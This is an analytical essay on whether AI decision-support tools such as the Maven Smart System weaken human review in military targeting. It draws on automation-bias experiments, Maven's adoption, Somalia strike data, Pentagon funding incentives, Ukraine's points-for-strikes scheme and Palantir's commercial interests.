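In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied a faster decision: whether to fire. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could fire by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips included boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and in some of those clips the labels were wrong.

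The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that the labels could be inaccurate.

However, participants did not always identify objects correctly by eye. In one scene, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. Read as an ordinary logit model, the published coefficients imply that in the sharper footage participants made the right choice about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time with the camera, so they would have shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could have helped a lot in this scene but apparently did not. In the other scene, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time, so labels could have helped very little.

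With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In the cabin scene, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error allows for an effect of about ten percentage points in either direction, which would matter a great deal to a person with a camera.

Attitude surveys also suggest that users are cautious. Kahn and colleagues report that recent American military samples trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. Servicemembers trust it more for non-lethal purposes, and when it is more precise and under some human control. However, respondents were answering about imagined systems, and people who favour careful oversight in a questionnaire may still skip a check on a night shift. The preference for human control could even make people less careful if each reviewer relies on another to do the checking, as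 in Snook's practical drift.

### From the experiment to the headquarters

Whether procedure can defeat a human-control policy depends on conditions that the researchers mostly left alone.

| Condition in a headquarters | What the experiments did with it |
|---|---|
| Written procedure | None is known to have compared two procedures. Dobos and colleagues gave everyone the same rule for opening fire |
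| Target quota | No published description mentions one |
| Time limit | Kahn and colleagues allowed 10 or 7 seconds, but also hid features of the aircraft to make rounds harder, so the effect of time alone is unknown |
| Fatigue | No published description mentions a test of it. The median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes |
| Commander's expectations | No published description mentions a commander who wanted more strikes, or fewer |

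Participants in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. This procedure probably made them less likely to defer to the advice. Analysts who open a queue of buildings that software has already labelled do not form an independent judgement first. The Australian participants also saw labels from the start and still ignored them, which is some evidence that the order matters less than it seems. But they were looking at a person on a screen, while an analyst may have only a blurred roof and a summary of intercepted calls.

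Kahn and colleagues left the five harder rounds out of their main count because an obscured feature could make the advice impossible to check. This was sensible for measuring mistakes, but it also removed the rounds most like headquarters work, where the software may have combined thousands of records that no reviewer could read in the time available.

A good system is also wrong far less often than the adviser in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The earlier example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the advice is now right for 190 of the 200 aircraft, and the analyst alone still gets 80 per cent right. The table compares an analyst who changes answers as rarely as before with one who has learned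 to accept the advice nine times in ten when it contradicts the first answer.

| | Cautious analyst | Trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice refused | 19 | About 4 |
| Right answer abandoned for wrong advice | About 1 | About 7 |
| Wrong answer that wrong advice confirmed | 2 | 2 |
| Total mistakes | About 22 | About 13 |
| The software's 10 mistakes that get through | About 3 | About 9 |

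The trusting analyst makes fewer mistakes overall, so an organisation that measures only total accuracy would judge this analyst the better one. But this analyst catches just one of the software's ten mistakes, and catching those is a large part of why the policy requires a human. The software alone would make 10 mistakes, fewer than either analyst, so commanders have a reasonable argument for encouraging trust. They need planted errors or later checks to see how many of the software's mistakes trusting analysts accept. They would also have to count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a friendly aircraft labelled as an enemy may be shot down, while an enemy aircraft labelled as friendly may get through to attack.

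### Careful people and hurried reviews

Evidence that individuals are cautious about machine advice is compatible with reports of very short reviews, such as the claim that Israeli staff approved targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds each. Workload sets the length of a review, however sceptical the reviewer is, as it did for the board that had 45 seconds per target. An analyst with a long queue may trust the software no more than before, and might reject many of its proposals in a laboratory.

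Refusing machine advice in a laboratory also has no consequences for participants. A cadet who keeps a first answer moves on to the next image, while an analyst who rejects a target may have to write a justification and defend it to a colonel. Aversion to machine advice could even lead a headquarters to make rejection harder. If commanders think that staff refuse too many good targets, they might order that every proposal above a certain score goes forward unless somebody objects within a minute. Individual scepticism would then have very little effect on the target list.

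Higher volume can also outweigh better accuracy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية* ("An Israeli study") reports a calculation that two researchers at the Open University of Israel made with hypothetical figures. If AI cut the rate of mistaken identifications by 90 per cent but the number of targets and attacks rose 300-fold, there would be 30 times as many mistaken identifications (300 × 0.1).

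Shereshevsky also worries that AI could lead armies to attack far more lawful targets. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with a system that could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and past wars were restrained partly because armies could not find and strike everything. More careful review would not restore that restraint, because reviewers would correctly confirm that the targets were lawful. He presents this as theory and accepts that a bitterly hostile army might strike as widely as it could even without the software.

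Kahn and colleagues write in their conclusion that if an SOP required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the cause would be a decision high in the organisation and not the operator's bias. This affects whether a case counts as an override. Staff who obey such an SOP have not breached it. If leaders with authority over the human-control policy approved the SOP, it is an authorised change. If the policy does not cover how to weigh the software's advice, the case is a gap in the policy. But if a local headquarters used the SOP to make a definite requirement for human judgement meaningless in practice, that would be nominal compliance.

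### An experiment on the procedure itself

Kahn and colleagues suggest that team-based laboratory experiments could test the effect of SOPs. Such an experiment might recruit 32 teams of serving staff, each with an analyst, a targeting officer, a lawyer and an approving officer. Every team would receive the same policy, that a person must judge each target on the evidence, and the same software, which would be right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers would then vary three things independently, with half the teams on each side:

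- Order: the analyst records a judgement before seeing the software's label, or sees the label first.
- Time: each target gets five minutes or 45 seconds, with files of equal difficulty.
- Expectation: the commander asks for sound decisions, or asks for 60 approved targets by the end of the session.

The teams would work full shifts for a week, long enough to become tired and develop habits. Because the researchers would know the software's errors, they could count the bad targets each team approved and the sound ones it refused. Screen recordings would show whether the analyst had opened the imagery before ticking the box to confirm a check. A team that ticked every box but opened few images would be complying only nominally.

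This design could detect fairly large effects. If each team encountered 20 of the software's errors, and teams varied in skill by about 15 percentage points, roughly 14 teams in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 70 per cent catch rate from a 50 per cent one. The design would probably not detect smaller differences, and testing combinations of conditions would require more teams.

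On the fourth day, the researchers would replace one member of each team. If newcomers picked up the shortcuts within a shift despite instructions to do the full check, the practice would have become a routine rather than one person's carelessness. On the fifth day, the commander would order every team to examine the original imagery, and half of the 45-second teams would also get five minutes per target. If only the teams with more time began to look properly, lack of time would be the main cause. If teams that had enough time all week still ticked the box without looking, the habit would have survived the order, and the researchers would have observed an override under controlled conditions.

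## Maven in American headquarters

For several years, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps changed a targeting procedure together with the software used for it, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The Corps, based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, commands units that the Army sends first in a crisis.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the fullest account of this work. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She wanted to explain why the project succeeded, and most of her interviewees had helped build or run it, so her account is better evidence of how the work changed than of what went wrong.

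### From a poor test to every combatant command

The Corps first tried Maven in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the Corps' artillery, said the test showed "the art of the possible", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that it did not go especially well. That December the Corps held the first of its Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which one digital targeting task took 743 minutes, according to MeriTalk.

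In these exercises, staff found and identified possible targets, filtered out the ones they could not lawfully strike, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. They started with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and note what frustrated them.

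The developers built the tool's workflow to suit the Corps' standard processes. Soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made the algorithms less accurate, and worked with the developers to improve them. In some cases operators switched algorithms off. The tool also affected procedure, since O'Callaghan could use each cycle to change how the unit worked. Allison's theory allows for this kind of change, because the staff had rehearsed the new way of working many times.

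A unit that revises its workflow every three months may not keep its written SOP up to date, which could make a breach harder to establish later.

By 2022 Maven was central to the Corps' targeting. General Michael Kurilla, who had championed it there, took elements of it to Central Command, C4ISRNET reported. Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), and every combatant command had licences by early 2026, though a licence does not show how much a command relies on the software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that there are now roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Corps was still using Maven to share targeting data at a Scarlet Dragon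 exercise in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War.

### Which steps changed

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to work "in about eight or nine systems" and move detections between them by hand. Maven combines this work on one screen, where a user can select an object the software has detected, compare the aircraft or artillery that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result.

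Maven also changed who sees a possible target early on. Artillery staff gained direct access to satellite data that they could not easily get before. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this was much of the aim of Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day. She said he wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to operations. In the warehouse example, a targeting officer might see the labelled trucks before any intelligence analyst had reviewed them. This removes a check only if the SOP no longer requires an analyst to review the target. In the Corps' version, as Probasco describes it, analysts still review the images that the software highlights, and the chain of command still approves each strike.

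Neither Probasco nor CSIS identifies a particular check, such as legal review, that the Corps used to run in sequence and now runs in parallel. Sections that share live data can work on the same target at once, however, and Maven's users can design such a workflow themselves.

Staff clearly stopped copying data by hand from system to system. None of these accounts describes a headquarters that abolished legal review or target validation. However, copying by hand could help catch errors, because somebody who retypes a coordinate has to look at it and may notice that two systems disagree. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". If no SOP ever required those informal checks, losing them would leave a gap without violating procedure. The loss might still be worth accepting, since retyping also introduces errors.

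### The 20 and the 2,000

Probasco wrote that the Corps had shown that its cell of roughly 20 people could match the work of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Maven's supporters cite this result more often than any other. Time-critical targeting deals with targets that cannot wait for the 72-hour timetable.

Probasco compares headcounts without dividing the 2,000 into jobs or saying whether the 20 include the company engineers who worked alongside them. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who moved and hid among civilians, while the Corps showed its ability in exercises. Sensors and satellites had also improved in the meantime, so the software cannot account for the whole difference.

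Later accounts of the staffing comparison are less careful. Two years afterwards, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had "accomplished" work that once required 2,000. They dated this to 2022, but CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

No published figure shows whether the 20 people made decisions as good as those of the 2,000. Kurilla judged the project by the efficiency of targeting, and Probasco gives no rate of wrong identifications or missed targets. Army leaders' goal for the system is one thousand "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one, but Probasco does not describe how anyone would grade them. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it infers this from features of the interface, such as the option for people to validate the software's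 labels, and cites no test.

Cukor said in March 2026 that before these tools, staff spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and 97 per cent on collecting data. If that was true of all 2,000 people in 2003, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time (2,000 × 0.03). Twenty people who spent all their time on analysis could do at most a third as much. Cukor was speaking loosely, and not about the 2003 cell, and much of the older analysis may have been duplication. Still, a smaller staff could spend less time in total thinking about targets, even if each person did nothing else.

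### "Accept, accept, accept"

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson, who published the book *Project Maven* that year, describes an Army artillery targeter who doubted the software at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. She argues that the process now moves so fast that staff are losing the ability to verify what they approve.

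One man's experience cannot show how common this is, and her description leaves out what the rules required of him and what a click did. CSIS describes analysts who validate the software's object labels, so he may only have been confirming that a shape was a truck, before anyone decided whether to strike it. If the click was a required check on the target and he regularly clicked without looking, that would be nominal compliance.

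His change of mind fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. The soldiers who switched algorithms off were more alert, but they had noticed a general drop in accuracy, which is much easier to spot than a single wrong label among hundreds of correct ones.

Manson also reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterwards. According to CSIS, these models can help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. CSIS also cites a fivefold gain in targeting speed, and its source is one anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, so this may be the same claim as the rise from 1,000 to 5,000. The daily figures describe processing capacity,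 not strikes, and "process" could mean anything from displaying a label to completing a file.

Central Command said that it hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson told Hendrix that AI was not necessarily the reason for so many strikes. Planners may have prepared many of those targets long before the war.

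### How much time is left for a check

The effect of higher volume on human review depends on staffing, which the military does not publish. If people do nothing but check targets around the clock, the average time available is:

minutes per check = (people on duty × 1,440) / (targets per day × checks per target)

In the table, ten people are on duty for all 1,440 minutes of the day, and each target gets three checks, for example by an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer. The numbers of people and checks are invented. The last row extends the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to a full day, although the goal refers only to a single hour.

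| Targets per day | Time per check with ten people | People on duty needed to keep 4.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 minutes (about 58 seconds) | 50 |
| 24,000 | 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) | 240 |

A headquarters that moved from 1,000 targets to 5,000 would therefore need five times as many reviewers to spend the same time on each check. That would cancel much of the reduction in staff that makes the software attractive.

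Some checks can take much longer than the 58-second average if others are shorter. Suppose the ten people give all 5,000 targets a 30-second first look, which takes 2,500 of their 14,400 minutes. If they dismiss 80 per cent at this stage, they have almost six minutes for each of two further checks on the remaining 1,000 targets. If they dismiss only 10 per cent, they have only about 80 seconds for each further check. Reviewers can therefore check a high volume of targets carefully as long as they reject most of what the software proposes at the first look.

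The software could also make each minute more useful by gathering the evidence on one screen, though perhaps not enough to make up for the lost time.

### Options a commander never sees

Better training might make officers less prone to automation bias. But software can also limit a decision by determining which options appear, and this would affect a commander with no automation bias just as much. Rosen and Anderson-Samways made a similar point about ranked lists.

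Maven could narrow the options a commander considers. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. In public demonstrations, users compare these assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose there are twelve ways to respond to the warehouse, and the screen shows the four that rank highest on those measures. A slower aircraft with a smaller bomb ranks sixth, so it does not appear. Watching the building for another day does not appear either, because the algorithm ranks only ways to strike. A sceptical commander might reject the top suggestion and still choose from the other three.

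The demonstrations may leave out other measures that the real system uses. CSIS says Maven also brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, so the ranking could take it into account.

A stronger objection is that staffs have always filtered options, as Air Force planners did during the Cuban missile crisis. Software might even widen the choice, because it can include units that a tired officer would forget. But civilian experts could challenge the planners' reasoning in 1962, whereas a commander can challenge a software ranking only if the software keeps the discarded options and shows why they scored badly. If the combatant commands shared a ranking, they could also all miss the same option.

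GZERO Media reports that the military responds to concerns about Maven by saying that commanders always make the final decision. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts this. Commanders can also ask for other options, send a target back or tell their staff to change the workflow. But the military's response only addresses who decides, and that person could still be choosing from a short list after a 58-second check. Most of the human-control policies described earlier would allow this, which leaves a gap unless a local SOP requires staff to present alternatives.

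In a strike in Syria, software had the opposite effect and added a target to the commander's view. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's object detection picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

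The commander made the final decision, but might not have had to make it without the detection. The label "vehicle", even if correct, could not show who was inside. The other information the commander had is not public, so it is unclear whether anyone skipped a required check.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's object-detection software reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, the version of Shabibi's (2026) article published by the monitoring group Airwars. The Corps first tried the Maven Smart System almost three years later, so the Somalia case concerns early image recognition and not the merged workflow.

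Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare alleged American strikes in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of his article. The last row is calculated from the other rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
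| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

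The number of strikes had other causes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. A retired brigadier general told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". Under the earlier rules, American forces could generally target suspected members of Al Shabaab, the country's main insurgent group, only if they threatened the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that the new directive allowed strikes on anyone judged to be a member and required less coordination between military and intelligence agencies. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how approval also moved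 from the White House down the chain of command.

These authorised changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike without any new software. The timing supports this explanation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose report is archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Nearly all of that year came before Maven reached Baledogle. The count combines the two countries, so it does not show how much of the rise was in Somalia.

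Airwars includes alleged strikes in its records, and its broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, according to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online. Narrower criteria could miss covert American strikes.

Maven may still have contributed, because a tool meant to find more targets could well lead to more strikes once looser rules made more people targetable. Manson reports that its early models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

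Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than his headline suggests. He also acknowledges that other changes contributed to the deaths. The data support this, but they do not show that Maven increased the harm, and they cannot rule out that the toll would have been higher without it. A Palantir spokesperson told him that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures.

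A comparison within the period of looser rules would be more informative. Researchers could compare the strikes from April to November 2017 with those from the following eight months, when the rules were much the same but Maven was in use. They would also need to know which strikes relied on the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

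## Organisational interests in faster targeting and in review

Faster targeting benefits several organisations. A headquarters can strike more targets with fewer staff, the office that runs the software can ask for more money, and the supplier can sell more of it. Careful checking benefits the lawyers and intelligence staff who do it, and any commander who would have to answer for a bad strike. It also benefits the staff who work to reduce civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon has cut. Budgets, contracts and memoranda document many of these interests, but they seldom show that an interest caused a change in how staff review targets.

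### Maven as a permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Palantir won a five-year contract worth $480 million in May 2024, and that the Pentagon raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In July 2025, the Army merged 75 existing contracts into a $10 billion framework agreement with Palantir, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. These figures are limits on what the government may spend, not amounts it has spent.

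Feinberg's order also put the Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of running the system, in place of the NGA, and gave responsibility for its security approval to the undersecretary for research and for its contracts to the Army. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) asked all 11 combatant commands about the change. Northern Command called it a "positive step" and Transportation Command had no concerns, while most of the others declined to comment or referred the questions to the Pentagon. The favourable replies are weak evidence of what the commands think privately, because their superiors had already ordered the change.

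Permanent funding could strengthen review. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven lacked formal training because the services don't organise it until they see a program of record. Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. However, his order lets the research office change the timetable for these reforms if a task would delay delivery to users.

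It is hard to tell from outside who is accountable for Maven. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that in November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed the programme. By then the Chief Digital and AI Office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website named only two leaders. There also seems to be no public confirmation that Maven completed the transition by the September deadline.

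More people are using Maven for more tasks. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes licences for the whole Marine Corps from 1 October. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines have also replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among the newer uses.

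This spread makes Maven harder to give up. Even if analysts distrust its target detection, a command that also files its reports and plans its ammunition supply in Maven cannot easily drop it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's main command-and-control platform, it would lock the Pentagon in "for a decade". The official distinguished software that suggests targets for people to review from software on which the military does the targeting itself, and thought program-of-record status could lead to the second.

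### What the January memorandum rewards

Hegseth's January memorandum ties money to the use of AI. The Department of War requires measures of usage and "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on them. The AI office must rank projects each month by speed and impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI go to the Pentagon's cost-assessment director for "resourcing adjustment". An officer planning an exercise therefore has a budgetary reason to include AI even where it adds nothing. Hegseth also writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

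Officials lower in the hierarchy have repeated this message. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and data sharing as "operational risks". In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink expects every leader to "dismantle barriers". A tester who wants another month to examine a targeting tool must now justify the delay.

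But Hegseth is rewarding the adoption of software and does not tell target reviewers to work faster. Maven is not one of his seven leading projects, and because it has its own budget line, it may depend less on usage figures than newer tools do. The AI office could also define "mission impact" to include errors caught. If a unit skipped a required check to improve its figures, that would still be a breach and not an authorised change to procedure, because rewarding speed does not waive the rule.

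There is less evidence about careers. The memorandum doesn't make an officer's promotion depend on AI use. Ambitious officers may expect superiors to notice who adopts it, but that is a guess.

Competition between services could speed up or slow down the adoption of AI tools. Hegseth wants small teams to compete, and he gave every service, command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the leading ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019), Andrew Imbrie had expected more resistance. Using a distinction from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, he argued that software that sorts surveillance footage threatens few people's jobs or standing, while autonomous battle management threatens many. As an example of resistance, he cited the X-47B, an experimental drone that the Navy declined to make a program of record.

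Commands have adopted Maven quickly, even though its role has grown from sorting footage to supporting battle management. "Everybody wants this," Mazol said, although he was promoting the system at the time. Circumstances may explain the quick adoption. Imbrie thought that bureaucratic rivalry matters less in a crisis and when top leaders give an issue their attention. In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and the defence secretary was personally pressing for AI. Maven also still leaves decisions to officers, so it may threaten them less than the autonomous systems Imbrie discussed would.

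### Why speed is easier to count than errors averted

Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, according to Harper. That is about 340 a day. Staff can easily produce such figures because the software records the time of each step. The total does not show how many of the targets were valid.

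An averted error is much harder to count. If a reviewer rejects the warehouse, nobody bombs it or assesses the damage, so the headquarters may never learn whether it held a family or an ammunition store.

Suppose two targeting cells each have 480 minutes for review, and one file in ten is wrong. The first cell spends one minute on each file and catches 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The second spends six minutes on each and catches 70 per cent. Neither rejects a sound target.

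| | One-minute look | Six-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 480 | 80 |
| Wrong files rejected | About 10 | About 6 |
| Targets approved | About 470 | About 74 |
| Wrong targets approved | About 38 | About 2 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 8.2% | 3.2% |

A commander who compares output sees that the hasty cell produced 470 targets and the other cell 74. The hasty cell would also look better on a count of errors caught, because it handles six times as many files. Only the last two rows show the drawbacks of haste, and nobody can fill them in without finding out which approved targets were wrong.

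Independent auditors could do this by re-examining a random sample of approved files. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two error rates apart, they would need about 330 files from each cell, assuming they spotted every error. At 20 minutes a file, that would take about 110 hours per cell. A headquarters could find the time, but the results might embarrass it, whereas output figures impress visitors and take almost no effort to produce.

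The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the unmeasured part. Even an analyst acting in good faith will probably come to treat producing targets as the job if the morning report always covers how many targets the cell produced and never how many mistakes it prevented.

### Ukraine's points for verified strikes

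Ukraine openly rewards units for strikes. Its Army of Drones Bonus programme, usually called ePoints, gives a unit points for each Russian soldier it kills or incapacitates and each weapon or vehicle it destroys. The unit must support each claim with at least two videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes how officials in Kyiv study the footage and award the points. The unit then spends them on drones and other equipment in an online government market, and the state pays the manufacturer.

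The rewards are large. In August 2025, *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2025) reported orders for 22,000 drones and electronic-warfare systems. *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) later reported that over 400 units had placed orders worth more than 33 billion hryvnias under the updated programme in less than a year.

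Officials change the point values to suit their priorities. The BBC reported 40 points for a destroyed tank and 20 for a damaged one. The Jerusalem Post quoted a government statement that the value of a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6. Officials doubled the value of a soldier in autumn 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports 12 points for an infantryman. A column in the same newspaper (2025) had by then put a tank at 8. A tank was therefore once worth as much as twenty soldiers, but a soldier may later have been worth more than a tank. The values are now classified, so outsiders can't confirm that the 12-point and 8-point figures applied at the same time.

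Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the points scheme and is now defence minister, told reporters, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." The New Voice of Ukraine also reports that the early values led units to favour showier targets. In April 2026, after the points for a soldier had doubled, officials claimed that Ukrainian forces had killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russians, the most in at least several months.

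Other causes could explain much of this. Russia was sending large numbers of infantry into attacks. The head of the agency behind the scheme said officials had raised the reward because Russian forces had pulled their equipment back and were relying on small groups of soldiers. Drone crews would probably have hit more infantry in these conditions even if the points had stayed the same.

The need for proof also affects which missions are rewarded. A drone operator told The New Voice of Ukraine that his unit flies 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, but that strikes it cannot confirm "don't count". A unit short of drones therefore has a reason to prefer a target it can film over a more important one it cannot.

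The points scheme is only partly relevant to AI-DSS. A drone pilot usually sees the target through a camera, and crews earn points for a strike whether or not software suggested it. But the scheme runs partly through DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count as an AI-DSS. Officials also use the verified strikes to train AI models, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). If crews mostly film what earns points, the training data will include many such targets and few missions that nobody could confirm.

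For a headquarters, the important omission is that the published descriptions mention no points for calling off a doubtful strike, although units can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. Ukraine's leaders set these rewards openly, so a shift towards infantry is an authorised change. It would point to an override only if crews regularly skipped a required check to earn points, and none of these reports describes that.

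### Palantir's position

Palantir has a commercial interest in Maven. Probasco told DefenseScoop that she thought the company had wanted program-of-record status, which she imagined was "pretty good for business". Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reported after Feinberg's decision that Palantir's share price had doubled in a year and that the company was worth nearly $360 billion. Palantir says that its system doesn't make lethal decisions and that people always approve the targets.

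Palantir also takes part in daily work, as its engineers did with the XVIII Airborne Corps, and the Marine Corps calls Maven "government-owned, contractor-operated", according to Vincent. These engineers quickly hear what annoys users. They have a commercial reason to remove a tedious step and less reason to add one, even if the step catches errors. This is an inference from their position, and no published account seems to show Palantir's staff weakening a required check. Working closely with the engineers also helped soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps get faulty algorithms improved.

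People also move between industry and government. Mike Gallagher, a former Marine intelligence officer and congressman, joined Palantir in 2024 to run its defence business. In 2025 the Army made Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, a lieutenant colonel in the reserve. Stanley led Project Maven inside the Pentagon, left for the private sector, and then returned to run the office that now manages it. People with such careers bring useful knowledge but also have a stake in the programme's reputation, and their career histories don't show which of these shaped a particular decision.

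Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, suspects a political motive. She told DefenseScoop that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is "incredibly close" to the vice president, and that such ties deserve scrutiny as a possible influence on decisions. Her call for scrutiny is reasonable, but the friendship is not evidence that Feinberg acted because of it, and Maven was already spreading under earlier contracts.

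Responsibility for bad data is less clear. The Marine Corps says the data in Maven belong to the Defense Department, while a contractor runs the platform. If the warehouse's record is three years old, the unit that entered it, the office that keeps the database and the company that displays it could each expect another to correct it. An SOP could prevent this by naming the person who must check the record's date before a file goes forward.

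Hegseth has tried to limit dependence on any one supplier. The Department of War tells programme managers to require interfaces that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. If the managers enforce this, the Pentagon could replace a poor targeting tool without giving up the rest of Maven.

### Interests that slow adoption

Organisational interests can also prevent the use of AI-DSS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied ammunition resupply and air strike planning, and found that access to data was the main obstacle in both. Units keep much of the data the software would need in their own slides and spreadsheets.

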